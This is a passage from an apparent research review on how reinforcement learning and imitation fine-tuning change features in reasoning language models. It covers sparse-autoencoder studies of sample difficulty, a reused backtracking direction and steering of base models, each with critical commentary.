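Which features GRPO strengthens may also depend on how hard the training problems are. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on easy, medium and hard problems. It measured difficulty by the model's success rate over eight attempts, and counted a problem as hard if all eight failed.

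To compare the runs, the researchers trained one sparse autoencoder on layer 16 of a model that had learned from all the problems, then applied it unchanged to the other runs' checkpoints. They scored each feature by how much more active it was on words associated with reasoning than on other words. They counted a feature as emerging at one difficulty level if its score rose strongly at that level but rose much less, stayed flat or fell at the other two.

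| Training problems | Emerging features | Typical changes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | Stronger features for direct calculation and short answers |
| Medium | 4 | Stronger features for checking, deriving and concluding |
| Hard | 35 | Weaker reasoning features; stronger ones for surface details, such as the letters that name points in geometry |

The autoencoder had a fixed dictionary of features, learned from a different tuned model, so it could only measure changes in those features. A rising score is therefore evidence of reweighting, although the paper interprets the 35 features as a sign that hard problems can create new ones. A feature's score also depends on the text, so it may change because the model writes differently.

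The model trained on hard problems had the larger feature change but solved 65.0% of MATH-500, compared with 72.2% for the one trained on all the problems. Some of its rewards came from lucky guesses, as when a model gave the correct angle in a geometry problem without any reasoning. GRPO then strengthens whatever features helped to produce the guess.

The study used its difficulty measure, which estimates the value at the prompt, only to sort the problems. It chose features by their link to reasoning words and didn't test whether any of them predicted success.

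### A backtracking direction from the base model

A model can also put an old feature to a new use. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, where a model abandons its current approach and tries another. Their tuned model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, learned by imitation.

"Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models" marks where the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B backtracks in its reasoning traces, then runs its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, over the same text. At layer 10, it averages the base model's hidden states from about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack and subtracts the average over the full traces. Adding the resulting direction to the distilled model's hidden states makes it write words such as "wait" much more often, but adding it to the base model's hidden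 states has no such effect.

A direction computed the same way from the distilled model had a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the base model's. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore already had the direction, and tuning changed how the model used it, which fits the definition of reuse. The direction had no strong link to the word "wait" in the output layer, so it didn't work simply by making that word more likely.

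The evidence doesn't yet support reading this direction as a signal that the current attempt is going badly, although that would be a good reason to backtrack. When Ward and colleagues used the direction as a probe, it was active through much of the text and didn't clearly track backtracking. Even random noise made the distilled model write "wait" somewhat more often. Researchers could test the interpretation by sampling continuations at many points in a trace and checking whether the direction is more active where fewer continuations succeed.

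### Steering a base model to reason like a tuned one

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared imitation and reward more widely, using nine pairs of base and tuned models. Four of the tuned models, from the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, learned from reward. Four R1-Distill models learned by imitation, and QwQ-32B learned by imitation and then from reward.

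For each pair, a small sparse autoencoder trained on sentences from the tuned model's reasoning sorted them into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result. A vector trained for each category steers the base model towards that kind of step. In the hybrid of the two models, the base model generates the solution. Wherever the two models predict different next tokens, the tuned model's hidden state determines the category, and the hybrid adds the matching vector to the base model's hidden state.

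They measured how much of the accuracy gap between the base and tuned models the hybrid closed. Three pairs share the base model Qwen2.5-32B, which makes them the fairest comparison. These are their results on MATH500:

| Tuned model | How it learned | Base | Hybrid | Tuned | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reward | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
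| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reward | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

The hybrids closed an average of 76% of the gap for the four reward-trained models across three sets of mathematics problems. The paper reports 11% for imitation-trained models, but its individual results average to 11% only if QwQ-32B is included. Without it, the four imitation-trained models average about 8%.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while imitation adds new ones. The specific vectors seem to matter, because in tests on two pairs of base and reward-trained models, random vectors of the same size made the base model worse. In the same tests, choosing categories at random closed only 20% to 28% of the gap between the models, compared with about 77% for the full method.

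However, the tuned model runs alongside the base model throughout and determines when to steer it. The hybrid therefore shows what the base model can do when the tuned model supplies the timing, but it doesn't show that the base model has the information to set the timing itself. If the timing depends on an estimate of whether the current attempt will succeed, that estimate could come entirely from the tuned model.

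Some of the gap may also have little to do with reasoning. The 32B base model solved 69.5% of GSM8K, slightly less than the 7B model's 71.5%, so something other than mathematical ability probably lowered its score, such as how it formats or ends its answers. The low results for models trained by imitation are also uncertain, because Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may be worse at capturing what those models learned.

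The results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B help reconcile this study with Ward and colleagues' study, which used the same pair of models. With this pair, the hybrid closed almost none of the gap and did worse than the base model on two of the three problem sets. A direction can exist in the base model and affect the tuned one but be little use for steering the base model, because the base model hasn't learned to respond to it.

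### Is any of these a feature for expected success?

None of these studies identifies a feature that predicts a model's own success. The closest is a feature for false information, which Minder and colleagues found in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and judged to be specific to that version. But truth is different from the model's own success, and comparing the chat model with the base model doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues found value neurons that are more directly related to success, but they used a pruned probe, not a crosscoder.

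General reuse of features is therefore only indirect evidence about success predictions. If a crosscoder had 16,000 features and 99% of them were shared, 160 would still be specific to one model, and a success signal could be among them. The signal might also be spread over many features, and tuning could make it easier to decode by changing each one slightly. A shared feature, like a probe, could also become a better predictor just because the labels changed.

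Researchers could test this by training a crosscoder on a base model and its RLVR-tuned version, using text from both models and a method that doesn't penalise decoder lengths. They would then measure how well each feature's strength in each model predicts success, using the same text and labels for both. If the best predictors were shared features that worked equally well in both models, that would support the view that tuning reuses existing features. If they were specific to the tuned model and passed Minder and colleagues' check, that would be much better evidence that tuning creates new features than any of these studies provides.
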